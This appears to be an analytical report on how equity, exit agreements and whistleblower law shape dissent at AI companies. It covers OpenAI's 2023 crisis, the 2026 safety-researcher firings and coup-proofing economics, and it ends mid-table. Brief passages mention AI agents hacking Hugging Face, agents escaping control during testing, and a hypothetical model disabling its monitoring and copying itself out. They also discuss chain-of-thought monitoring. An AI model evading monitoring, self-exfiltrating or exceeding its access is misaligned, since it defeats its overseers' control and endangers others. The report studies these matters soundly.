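
### The powers the board didn't use

During those five days, Altman's opponents on the board formally held power over staff equity. Through OpenAI GP, they controlled the tender offer and the terms on which anyone who resigned could keep their vested units.

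The board doesn't appear to have used this leverage over employees' equity, and it would have struggled to. The executives who ran OpenAI day to day were working to bring Altman back. The investors, who would have been needed as buyers in a tender offer, also wanted him back. Threatening employees' equity would have confirmed their fear that it wasn't safe with the board.

So the board's formal control over the equity won it no support. Staff sided with the person they expected to make their units valuable, even though the board could legally have cancelled those units. If money moved them, it was mainly because they had a stake in the company's success, rather than because their equity could be taken away. The events of November 2023 may show that a chief executive can win loyalty by making staff rich, but they are poor evidence that he can win it by threatening to take equity away.

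### Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who held out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not signed the employees' letter "despite pressure to do so". He thought it was probably right for the board to resign, as the letter demanded, because it had lost the staff's trust, but he objected that the signers had not asked for an independent board to replace it. He believed the most senior of the others who did not sign were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, both of whom had left OpenAI by the time of the 2024 interview.

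Aschenbrenner's view supports the explanation that the board's silence turned employees against it. He had no vested equity and refused to join the campaign for Altman, yet he agreed that the directors should leave.

OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, shortly before his first equity would have vested. By his account, a company lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI told staff that it had fired him for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments. He also said the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him because it had already warned him about a security memo he sent to board members. This is one side of a dispute, and he conceded that he may have been annoying about security. He and OpenAI had so many complaints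 about each other that nobody can say how much his missing signature contributed to the firing.

OpenAI then offered Aschenbrenner the equity, close to $1 million, if he would sign its exit papers. He refused, saying, "Freedom is priceless." Daniel Kokotajlo had also refused to promise silence when a large sum was at stake. He had risked units he had already earned, while Aschenbrenner turned down money he would not otherwise have received.

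In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, signed a public letter asking the companies to let employees warn the public about risks from AI. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. OpenAI had promised less than two weeks earlier not to cancel vested units. The current employees may have been protecting unvested equity, or they may have wanted to keep their jobs and good relations with colleagues, as they would have even if they were paid only a salary.

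### Whether the removal could have held

Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that the exit papers may have saved Altman's job. He thinks it plausible that if OpenAI had lacked that leverage in November 2023 and everyone had been free to speak, Altman's removal would have lasted without destroying the company, because former employees would have revealed ways in which he had not been candid. He thinks this outcome rather probable if the directors had also spoken freely.

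Free speech by former employees could have changed the outcome on its own only if four conditions held. They had to know something damaging about Altman that the staff didn't know, and the promise of silence had to be what kept them from saying it. They then had to come forward within about four days, and enough of the staff had to believe them. If each condition had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%.

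The second step looks weak. Confidentiality duties would still have kept former staff from revealing much of what they knew. The three former employees in Clark and colleagues' report also hoped to sell in the same tender offer, which gave them a reason to keep quiet whether or not they had signed anything.

The people with the most evidence were also not former employees. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages for the board, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The directors already had material of this kind. They decided not to describe it to the staff, possibly because of legal worries or to protect their sources, but not because of OpenAI's exit papers for departing employees.

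The claim is more convincing over a longer period. If former staff had been free to criticise Altman since 2019, when OpenAI introduced the condition on equity, employees might have viewed him less favourably before the crisis began and given the board a few more days to make its case. Nothing in the record can confirm this, because former staff bound by nondisparagement promises could not reveal how much criticism they were withholding.

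### Staff pressure over a political donation

OpenAI staff opposed Greg Brockman, one of their own leaders, over his support for Leading the Future. The group is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums as long as it spends them independently of candidates. It backs candidates for Congress who favour the AI industry. It announced that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that they paid the first half but not the second.

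Employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. They raised the matter at a tense meeting in May 2026 with Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team and had advised on setting up the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Kwon previewed a blog post for employees on 1 June. OpenAI wrote in the post that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more.

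Staff pressure probably contributed to Brockman's decision to stop, but the timing suggests it wasn't the only cause. The second payment was due by the end of March, so it was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May, though earlier complaints may have delayed it. Brockman also had his own reason to stop, having said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in claiming a victory.

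The critics risked their standing with senior executives and, if they were dismissed, their unvested equity. They risked less than they would have by opposing OpenAI's own plans, because Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity and the company was distancing itself from the super PAC by June. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, publicly said that he disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC, but did so while praising OpenAI's post. Those who spoke up in May risked more, particularly if OpenAI was closer to the super PAC than it admitted. An operative at an affiliated organisation had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his funders, which both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied.

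Owning equity may even have encouraged the criticism. Staff warned managers that the donation was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ* (2026), which summarised the Slack messages published by Semafor. A shareholder worried about the company's value could have made the same argument. Support for the leader and concern for the share price led to the same action in November 2023, but here they conflicted, and some staff opposed the leader.

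In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. That is much less than Brockman's $25 million, and much less than the average of about $11 million that each of roughly 600 OpenAI staff received for shares sold in October 2025. If some of the donors were among those sellers, equity had given them money to spend against Brockman's political cause, and enough savings that losing their jobs would not have ruined them.

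### "Pacing the Frontier" and Jacob Coxon

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 open letter on the speed of AI development. Many presumably owned equity that would lose value if slower development meant slower growth. But as with the 2023 letter, one more signature would hardly change that value, so even an employee with a large stake lost little by signing.

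Because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, signing it is weak evidence that an employee would defy her employer. An employee who signed before knowing that her company would agree took a risk, perhaps to her next promotion or equity grant, but one who signed afterwards was supporting her company's stated position. We would need to know when each person signed to tell which of them took that risk.

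Comparing the letter's signatories with the 97% who signed in 2023 would also be misleading, because staff in 2023 faced a crisis at their own company, with a sale of their shares at stake and a decision due within days. The letter's 1,100 signatories, spread across several companies, were a minority, since OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees by 2026, but a person can agree with a general letter about AI and never get round to signing it.

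Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Anthropic went public about ten weeks later. The unvested equity was not enough to keep him at the company or stop him from criticising the industry.

His case is evidence more about whether equity keeps employees from leaving than about whether it keeps them quiet, because once he had decided to leave, giving the warning put no more of his unvested equity at risk. It is unclear whether Anthropic objected to what he said, but it had been removing nondisparagement terms from its standard agreements since 2024. How much he gave up depends on how much equity he had and how soon it would have vested. An employee who leaves a month before a large grant vests gives up far more than one who leaves three years before.

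### Measuring the effect of equity on dissent

These cases show that equity doesn't always prevent dissent. We can't tell from them how often it does, because people who keep quiet to protect their shares rarely appear in the news. If reporters found a hundred public critics, there might have been 1,000 worried employees, 90% of whom stayed silent, or 200, half of whom did.

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks AI company staff how much equity they hold and whether they would criticise their leaders. Such a survey would be hard to do well, because staff with unusually large holdings might be easy to identify from their answers, and those bound by secret agreements might not be able to answer honestly.

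Comparing what employees did would avoid some of these problems. Those who had just passed the two-year holding period for OpenAI's October 2025 share sale could turn a large part of their wealth into cash, while colleagues who had narrowly missed it could not. The two groups should otherwise have been similar, so if more of those who could sell went on to criticise the company, the cash would be a likely reason. Anthropic's staged lock-up would allow a similar comparison.

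So few people speak out that an effect would be hard to detect. Suppose 100 employees fell just short of the two-year mark and 100 just past it, and that being able to sell doubled the share who criticised the company from 3% to 6%. The researcher would be comparing three critics with six, a gap that could easily arise by chance. She would need about 750 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and not many more than 600 people sold shares in October 2025.

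## Which of these terms the law permits, and whom it protects

In the United States, several kinds of law determine what a company can do to an employee who criticises it or refuses to sign its exit papers. State wage law and company law govern her equity, and several statutes limit how far an agreement can restrict what she says. Whether whistleblower laws protect a warning depends mostly on who receives it.

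### Vested equity and the demand for a release

Section 206.5 of California's Labor Code bars an employer from requiring a worker to release a claim to wages already due unless it has paid those wages. A release obtained in violation of this rule is void, and the employer commits a misdemeanour. Suppose a restaurant owes a cook $3,000 for last month, and they disagree about another $800 of overtime. They can settle the overtime for $400, but the restaurant has to pay the $3,000 whether or not the cook signs anything.

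OpenAI's exit papers asked people to sign a release to keep what they had earned, which would breach this section only if vested units count as wages. California defines wages broadly, as all amounts for work an employee has done, and its courts include bonuses and profit-sharing. But in *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999) a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under a related section, because an option is a right to buy shares, not an amount of money. OpenAI's profit participation units were neither shares nor options, so a lawyer could argue either way.

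The leading California case on equity that employees lose by leaving is *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take part of his pay as discounted stock that would vest after two years. He resigned before then and lost both the stock and the pay he had put into it. He sued for unpaid wages, and the California Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that an employee earns incentive pay when she meets its conditions, which often include staying for a set time.

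*Schachter* therefore doesn't help an employee who wants her unvested equity back, but it does help someone like Ruth, the invented employee with 2,600 vested units, who had stayed as long as the schedule required. OpenAI could have replied that its 2023 agreement also required a signed release, and that nobody had fully earned her units until she signed. If that argument worked, any employer could escape section 206.5 by making a signature a condition of earning the wage. The Labor Code also bars private agreements from setting aside these wage rules. And unlike Schachter, who failed to complete two years' work, Ruth had done all of hers.

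A former employee who won under section 206.5 might still have been bound to silence. The section voids releases of wage claims, but an arbitrator might have separately enforced her promise not to criticise the company. She would then have needed another argument, such as economic duress. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a small excavation firm billed a customer about $72,000 for finished work. The customer offered $50,000, take it or leave it, in return for a release. The firm was close to ruin and signed, but a California appeals court let it recover the rest. The court distinguished hard bargaining from withholding money that one knows one owes. OpenAI's position was stronger than the customer's if it honestly believed that its agreement entitled it to the release.

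### Why Delaware matters

OpenAI's staff mostly worked in San Francisco, but Aestas, the company that held their units, was formed in Delaware. Delaware law aims to enforce agreements among a limited liability company's members as fully as possible, and the state's courts have applied this policy in recent cases.

In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), a financial firm refused to pay six former partners who had joined competitors. Their partnership agreement had promised them further payments over the four years after they left, on condition that they did not compete. A lower court found the condition unreasonable. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts should enforce such a term without asking whether it is reasonable, barring something like bad faith or unconscionability. The court reasoned that a partner who would lose money for competing can still choose to compete,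 which a ban would prevent.

In *LKQ v. Rutledge*, decided that December, the Delaware court extended the *Cantor Fitzgerald* rule beyond partnerships, applying it to a plant manager's agreement with LKQ, a distributor of car parts. The manager, Robert Rutledge, had received restricted stock units. After he left for a competitor, LKQ demanded the proceeds of stock he had already sold.

California's supreme court had reached nearly the opposite result decades earlier in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), when it refused to let a company stop a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor.

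The Delaware cases would have helped OpenAI less than they seem to. The partners and Rutledge had agreed in advance to terms that spelled out what they would lose and why, while OpenAI's agreement required a release "acceptable to the Company" and did not mention criticism. A court that holds parties to their contracts could well conclude that the staff never agreed to keep silent. Delaware also doesn't allow a company agreement to remove the implied duty of good faith, which limits how a company may use its discretion, including in deciding whether a release is acceptable.

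A dispute over Ruth's units might have begun with which state's law applied. Ruth would have called the units wages and argued for California law. California courts can refuse to apply another state's law if it conflicts with a fundamental California policy and California has the greater interest in the case. Section 925 of the Labor Code also lets a California employee void a condition of employment that deprives her of the protection of California law in a dispute arising there, unless her own lawyer helped negotiate it. OpenAI would have answered that the units were an ownership interest, and that the rights of a company's members normally follow the law of the state where the company was formed.

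No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's exit terms. The papers required private arbitration of disputes, most people signed, and OpenAI dropped the threat before anyone is known to have tested it. A similar question could still arise, because OpenAI's new operating company is also a Delaware corporation and now grants restricted stock units, the instrument at issue in *LKQ*. OpenAI's promise of May 2024 never to cancel "Vested Units" predates those grants.

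### What silence an employer can buy

If Ruth's employer had offered her $100,000 in severance to stop criticising it, the agreement would usually have been lawful. American law restricts such agreements mainly by protecting speech about certain subjects or to certain listeners.

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, broadly limited nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses in *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had permanently furloughed 11 workers and offered them severance agreements containing both. The Board held that offering such terms was itself unlawful, because they would discourage workers from discussing their working conditions with each other, a union or the Board. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024 without endorsing all of the Board's reasoning. In February 2025 the Board's acting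 general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew a memo that had read the decision broadly. The withdrawal made prosecutions less likely but didn't overturn the decision, which only the Board or a court can do.

*McLaren Macomb* does not protect supervisors or managers, because federal labour law excludes them, so a senior researcher who runs a team may have no claim. The law protects what workers do together about their pay and conditions. A complaint that researchers lose equity if they speak to the press would probably qualify, but one former employee's essay on the chance that AI kills everyone probably would not.

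California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, covers a narrower subject but more people. An employer can't use a separation agreement to stop someone from discussing conduct at work that she reasonably believes is unlawful, including harassment and discrimination. A nondisparagement clause must state this exception. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline included five business days unless a public holiday fell that week, so it may have been legal, though harsh. The Act doesn't protect someone who criticizes her employer for conduct she considers reckless but lawful.

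Under section 1541 of the California Civil Code, a written release ends an obligation even if the person giving it receives nothing in return. If California law governed OpenAI's exit agreements, a later email that plainly "released" a former employee needed no payment to bind the company. An email saying only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement would be easier to dispute.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

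Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone from impeding a person's efforts to tell the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle a case over separation agreements that let departing employees complain to the SEC but made them give up any reward it might pay for their information.

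OpenAI's General Release also had employees give up SEC whistleblower rewards. These rewards can reach 30% of the penalties collected in a successful case, so without one, someone may not be able to afford the risk of coming forward.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, nondisclosure and severance agreements. They objected to the waiver of whistleblower rewards and alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that its nondisparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. The General Release that Vox published did exempt complaints to agencies, but the allegation could still be accurate for other agreements. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it tell staff about their rights.

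Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who had received the complaint, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a chilling effect on whistleblowers, and he asked Sam Altman for copies of the agreements. Five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman on 22 July to ask whether OpenAI would commit to not enforcing permanent nondisparagement agreements. They also asked it to remove any terms that could punish critics, such as the power to exclude people from tender offers.

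Altman wrote publicly on 1 August that in May OpenAI had "voided" the nondisparagement terms and the provisions on cancelling vested equity. This went further than some of the company's emails to former staff, and it overstated the facts, because people with mutual agreements were still bound. His statement did not address tender offers. No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. The SEC often investigates for years without disclosing it, so this doesn't show that the agency rejected the complaint. A fine the size of Monolith's would hardly have mattered to OpenAI.

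### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but what Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to warn people about might have been legal. In 2024, before California and the European Union had rules in force for the most advanced models, a company could build a system its own researchers thought catastrophic without clearly violating any statute. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million and describes his legal protection as scant.

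The public letter that he and twelve others signed in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to fill the gap themselves by accepting four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
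3. It would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

As worded, the first principle would bar a company from excluding a critic from a tender offer, because exclusion hinders a vested benefit even though it doesn't cancel it. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed, and if she was wrong she could publish information that helped a competitor or a hostile government. The letter's signatories argued that a company could avoid this by providing a channel that worked, and they accepted that staff should not release confidential information needlessly while such a channel existed.

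Legislators have since dealt with part of the problem, but with a much shorter list of permitted listeners.

| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | Suspected breaches of law | Government, or people inside the company with authority to act | In force |
| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | In force since January 2026 |
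| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failures to respond to specific dangers | Federal government, or a superior | Pending in Congress on 5 November 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former staff, contractors and others with work-based knowledge | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

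SB 53 bars developers of the largest AI models from using a contract or policy to stop covered staff from making a permitted report, and from punishing staff who make one. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, through means such as weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control.

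Suppose Ruth tests models at such a company and sees one of them disable its monitoring and copy itself to an outside server. If she has good reason to fear a disaster on that scale, SB 53 protects her if she tells the attorney general, but not if she tells a newspaper or a charity. A colleague who recruits engineers and hears about the same incident would have no protection under SB 53, because assessing such risks is not part of his job.

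The recruiter may still be able to use the older section 1102.5, which covers every employee who reports a suspected breach of law. SB 53 made more conduct illegal by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who learns that her company has skipped a test promised in its framework can now report an illegal act, although skipping the same test might have been legal before 2026.

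The federal bill would protect more people. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it covers independent contractors as well as current and former employees, and it protects reports that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if no law forbids the danger. A person would have six years to bring a claim. The bill protects against retaliation but offers no reward, so someone who gives up a large equity grant to report a danger would bear that loss unless she could prove the company caused it by retaliating. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in November.

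European law protects disclosure to a wider audience. Under the EU whistleblower directive, a person may go to the public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the person has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. No contract can waive these rights. The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting such a risk can itself be a breach. Someone employed in Paris or Dublin could enforce these rights in a local court. A researcher employed in San Francisco could also report to European regulators, but would struggle to get a European remedy for losing their job.

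### The October 2026 dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped start the staff campaign for "pacing" AI development. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential 2025 paper on reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. These notes can show that a model is planning to misbehave, and all three researchers wanted companies to avoid new designs that would leave fewer notes to read.

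The most detailed account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak and called in several employees, including these three. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear in chats on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

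Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to reporters. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let the testing organisation METR and Redwood Research examine its records, and METR hired Greenblatt to help with the inquiry. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that work and said he spoke to Greenblatt on the company's messaging system and on Signal. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on readable models with Greenblatt, and that he had first removed company secrets from it.

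OpenAI gave general reasons for firing the three researchers. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Its research leaders wrote in a note on 9 October that the inquiry had found a breach that went beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

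The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak wrote that the company told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply, "talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI fired him for objecting to the loss of readable reasoning. Balesni called the stated reason a pretext.

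In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for her work, had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman then told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. It is therefore unclear what Wang did wrong, unless the company objects to something she did with the email. She denies sharing it.

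OpenAI's vagueness is suspicious but has innocent explanations. An employer that publicly accuses someone of leaking can face a defamation claim, and describing a leaked design would leak it further. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying little. He also recalls that OpenAI told Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 exactly why it had fired him, and that this made the company look worse.

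OpenAI questioned other employees too, and reporters have named only three whom it dismissed. That is consistent with OpenAI having found evidence against those three, but also with its having used the leak inquiry to get rid of its most outspoken critics.

### Whether the law protects the three researchers

Soon after the dismissals, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that California protects whistleblowers who tell the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but not those who tell "private third parties or the press" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

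He appears to be correct on the law. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 both list the permitted recipients, and neither includes METR. A federal trade secrets statute lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law, but it doesn't cover disclosure to a private testing group.

Adding such groups carries risks, because a private organisation may have weak security, may employ people who later join competitors, and answers to no voter or court for its choice of whom to tell. But METR has many people who can judge whether a new model design is dangerous, while a state attorney general's office may have few. The second principle of the "Right to Warn" letter named an independent organisation for that reason. A company can also permit disclosures itself. Anthropic's agreement with METR, according to the Hindustan Times, specifies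 what staff may share with its evaluators and excludes model designs. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to write down similar rules for working with outside groups.

Bullock's point settles the case only if OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni for talking to outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI actually fired him for his objections inside the company, and Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a board member. Both state laws protect some internal complaints. As safety researchers, Korbak and Balesni may well count as covered staff under SB 53, but they would have to show that their objections described a specific and substantial danger. The law covers the catastrophe of a model escaping human control, but a fear that some future design will make models harder to monitor relates to that danger only indirectly.

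If they could show that, the rules on proof would help them. Under both state laws, an employee must show that a protected complaint probably contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. OpenAI would have to produce the messages or documents it has so far described only as a breach of trust. It would probably win if they show that someone passed on a secret design. But its case would look weak if they show only that Korbak used an unapproved app to talk to an auditor about an audit, especially if other employees did the same and kept their jobs.

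Sayidali and colleagues illustrate how hard retaliation is to prove with the case of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can see that a complaint came before a dismissal, but if an employee complains often, a dismissal for any reason is likely to come shortly after a complaint.

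Wang may also have an argument under California law, which forbids employers to punish workers for political activity. The letter she signed asked the US government to slow AI development, and if OpenAI had fired her for signing it, the company would probably have broken the law. That motive would be hard to prove, because more than a thousand others signed and Altman later endorsed the idea of pacing.

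Without a statute that protects them, the three have little legal recourse. California employment is normally "at will", which means a company can dismiss someone for any reason that isn't illegal, or for none. OpenAI generally had no duty to give them written reasons. None of the three is known to have sued.

The dispute quickly drew in politicians. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and that he would demand answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already sent the company a subpoena, and he sued it on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He is suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices over how OpenAI tested dangerous models. A victory for the state would not decide whether the dismissals were lawful.

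The suit shows why a protected route to the attorney general matters. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has yet tested these claims. SB 53 would protect a safety-team employee who gave that information to the attorney general's office with good reason to think it revealed a catastrophic danger, but OpenAI could lawfully fire her for giving it to METR without permission.

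Neither side has said publicly what happened to the researchers' equity. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI after writing their 2025 paper, so they had been there for less than two years and probably forfeited most of their first grants because the equity had not vested. Under the two-year holding rule OpenAI used for its 2025 sale, they could not yet have sold any of the rest. All three publicly criticised the company within about a week of losing their jobs, so if OpenAI offered them money for their silence, they had evidently not accepted it.

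## How rulers pay officers to stay loyal

Rulers used pay, posts and property to keep armed men loyal long before companies issued equity, and economists and political scientists have used data from several decades of coups to test how well this works. In a coup, soldiers or other insiders try to remove the head of government by unconstitutional means. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, uses a list of 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. In 227 of them, the plotters kept the leader out of office for at least a week.

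Coup-proofing is anything a ruler does to make a coup less likely. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-proofing*, studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose rulers relied on special loyalties such as family and sect, built parallel armies and set up security agencies to watch for plots. The rulers also encouraged technical expertise in the regular army and funded the parallel forces and agencies generously. A parallel army makes a coup harder to carry out, while material payoffs (pay, posts, housing, land or business income) make officers less willing to try one. Powell's examples include state jobs in Kenya and Ivory Coast and the subsidised beer that Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia used to court his soldiers.

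### The price of a loyal officer

A ruler needs armed men to protect him from foreign armies, rebels and crowds, but the same men could remove him. Suppose a successful coup would be worth V to an officer and has a probability p of succeeding. If failure would cost him nothing more than his pay, he stays loyal only if

w ≥ pV,

where w is the value of whatever the ruler gives him for staying loyal and would take away if he plotted. If a coup would bring a colonel $2 million and has a 20% chance of success, his loyalty costs $400,000.

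Failed plotters usually face prison, exile or death as well. If the colonel puts the cost of that at F, the condition becomes

w ≥ pV − (1 − p)F.

With F at $300,000, the price of the colonel's loyalty falls to $160,000. If the ruler then creates a presidential guard that cuts the chance of success to 10%, the right-hand side drops to minus $70,000, and the colonel stays loyal without a bonus. But the guard's own officers could also stage a coup, so the ruler has to pay them.

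About half the attempts on Powell's list succeeded, but p is probably much lower than 50% for a typical officer, because those who tried presumably rated their chances higher than the many who never tried.

A ruler can't save money by paying only his generals, because colonels, majors and captains have all launched coups, as Collier and Hoeffler (2006) point out in *Grand Extortion*. If 500 officers could each start a coup, paying each of them $160,000 would cost $80 million.

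Rulers also have to pay more for loyalty when officers have more to gain from a coup. Collier and Hoeffler found that an increase in foreign aid from 5.4% to 9.9% of national income raised the risk of a coup by 37%, which fits the idea that officers are more tempted when the state has more money to take. *Coups d'état and defense spending* (Bove and Nisticò, 2014) compared 40 countries that had coups with "synthetic" versions of them, built from similar countries to estimate what would have happened otherwise. It found that successful coups led to a large increase in the share of national income spent on the military. Rulers therefore have to match, in part, what officers could gain by setting their own budget.

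### Promises of future pay

A ruler who is short of cash may offer a pension or a raise next year instead. This is cheaper only if officers believe him. They have reason to doubt him, because he needs them most when a crowd is outside the palace and would be better off keeping the money once the crowd has gone home.

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a rich elite that needs soldiers to hold off democracy. The elite can pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or pay less and risk that they take power for themselves.

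The problem becomes worse if the country turns democratic. An elected government has little use for an army built to repress its voters, so it will want to shrink that army as soon as it safely can. Officers expect this, and although the government may promise to leave them alone, it can't bind itself to keep the promise. Because the army is strongest before the cuts begin, some officers will prefer to stage a coup early.

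Suppose a general needs $400,000 to stay loyal, and the new government promises him a pension worth $500,000. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will cancel the pension, the promise is worth only $200,000 to him, and the government has to pay him the other $200,000 in cash. A poor democracy may be unable to pay that much cash to everyone who could threaten it, even if it intends to honour the pensions.

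A government's promises to its officers are more believable when it has a lasting need for its army. Officers guarding a dangerous border can expect the state to still want them in ten years. A ruler can also build a record of keeping promises. Officers who have watched 20 years of predecessors collect their rewards have good reason to expect their own, and a ruler who cheated one retiring general would alarm everyone still serving.

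### Replaceable supporters

The condition w ≥ pV treats the value of a coup as fixed, but an officer who joins one can't be sure that the new ruler will keep him. This doubt is central to *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors. Every ruler depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in power, drawn from a larger pool of people who could serve in it. A challenger can promise his early backers anything, but once he is secure, he can choose a new coalition from the whole pool and may leave many of them out.

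Suppose a ruler needs 50 officers and has $100 million a year to spend. A challenger can offer the whole $100 million to the 50 officers who defect to him this year, or $2 million each. After this year, the challenger picks 50 supporters at random and pays them what the old ruler paid. An officer who expects to serve this year and ten more compares 11 years of guaranteed pay with $2 million now and only a chance of being kept on for the next ten years. The lowest pay that keeps him loyal depends on how many others could do his job.

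| Officers in the pool | Chance of a place under the new ruler | Lowest yearly pay that keeps an officer loyal | Left for the ruler each year |
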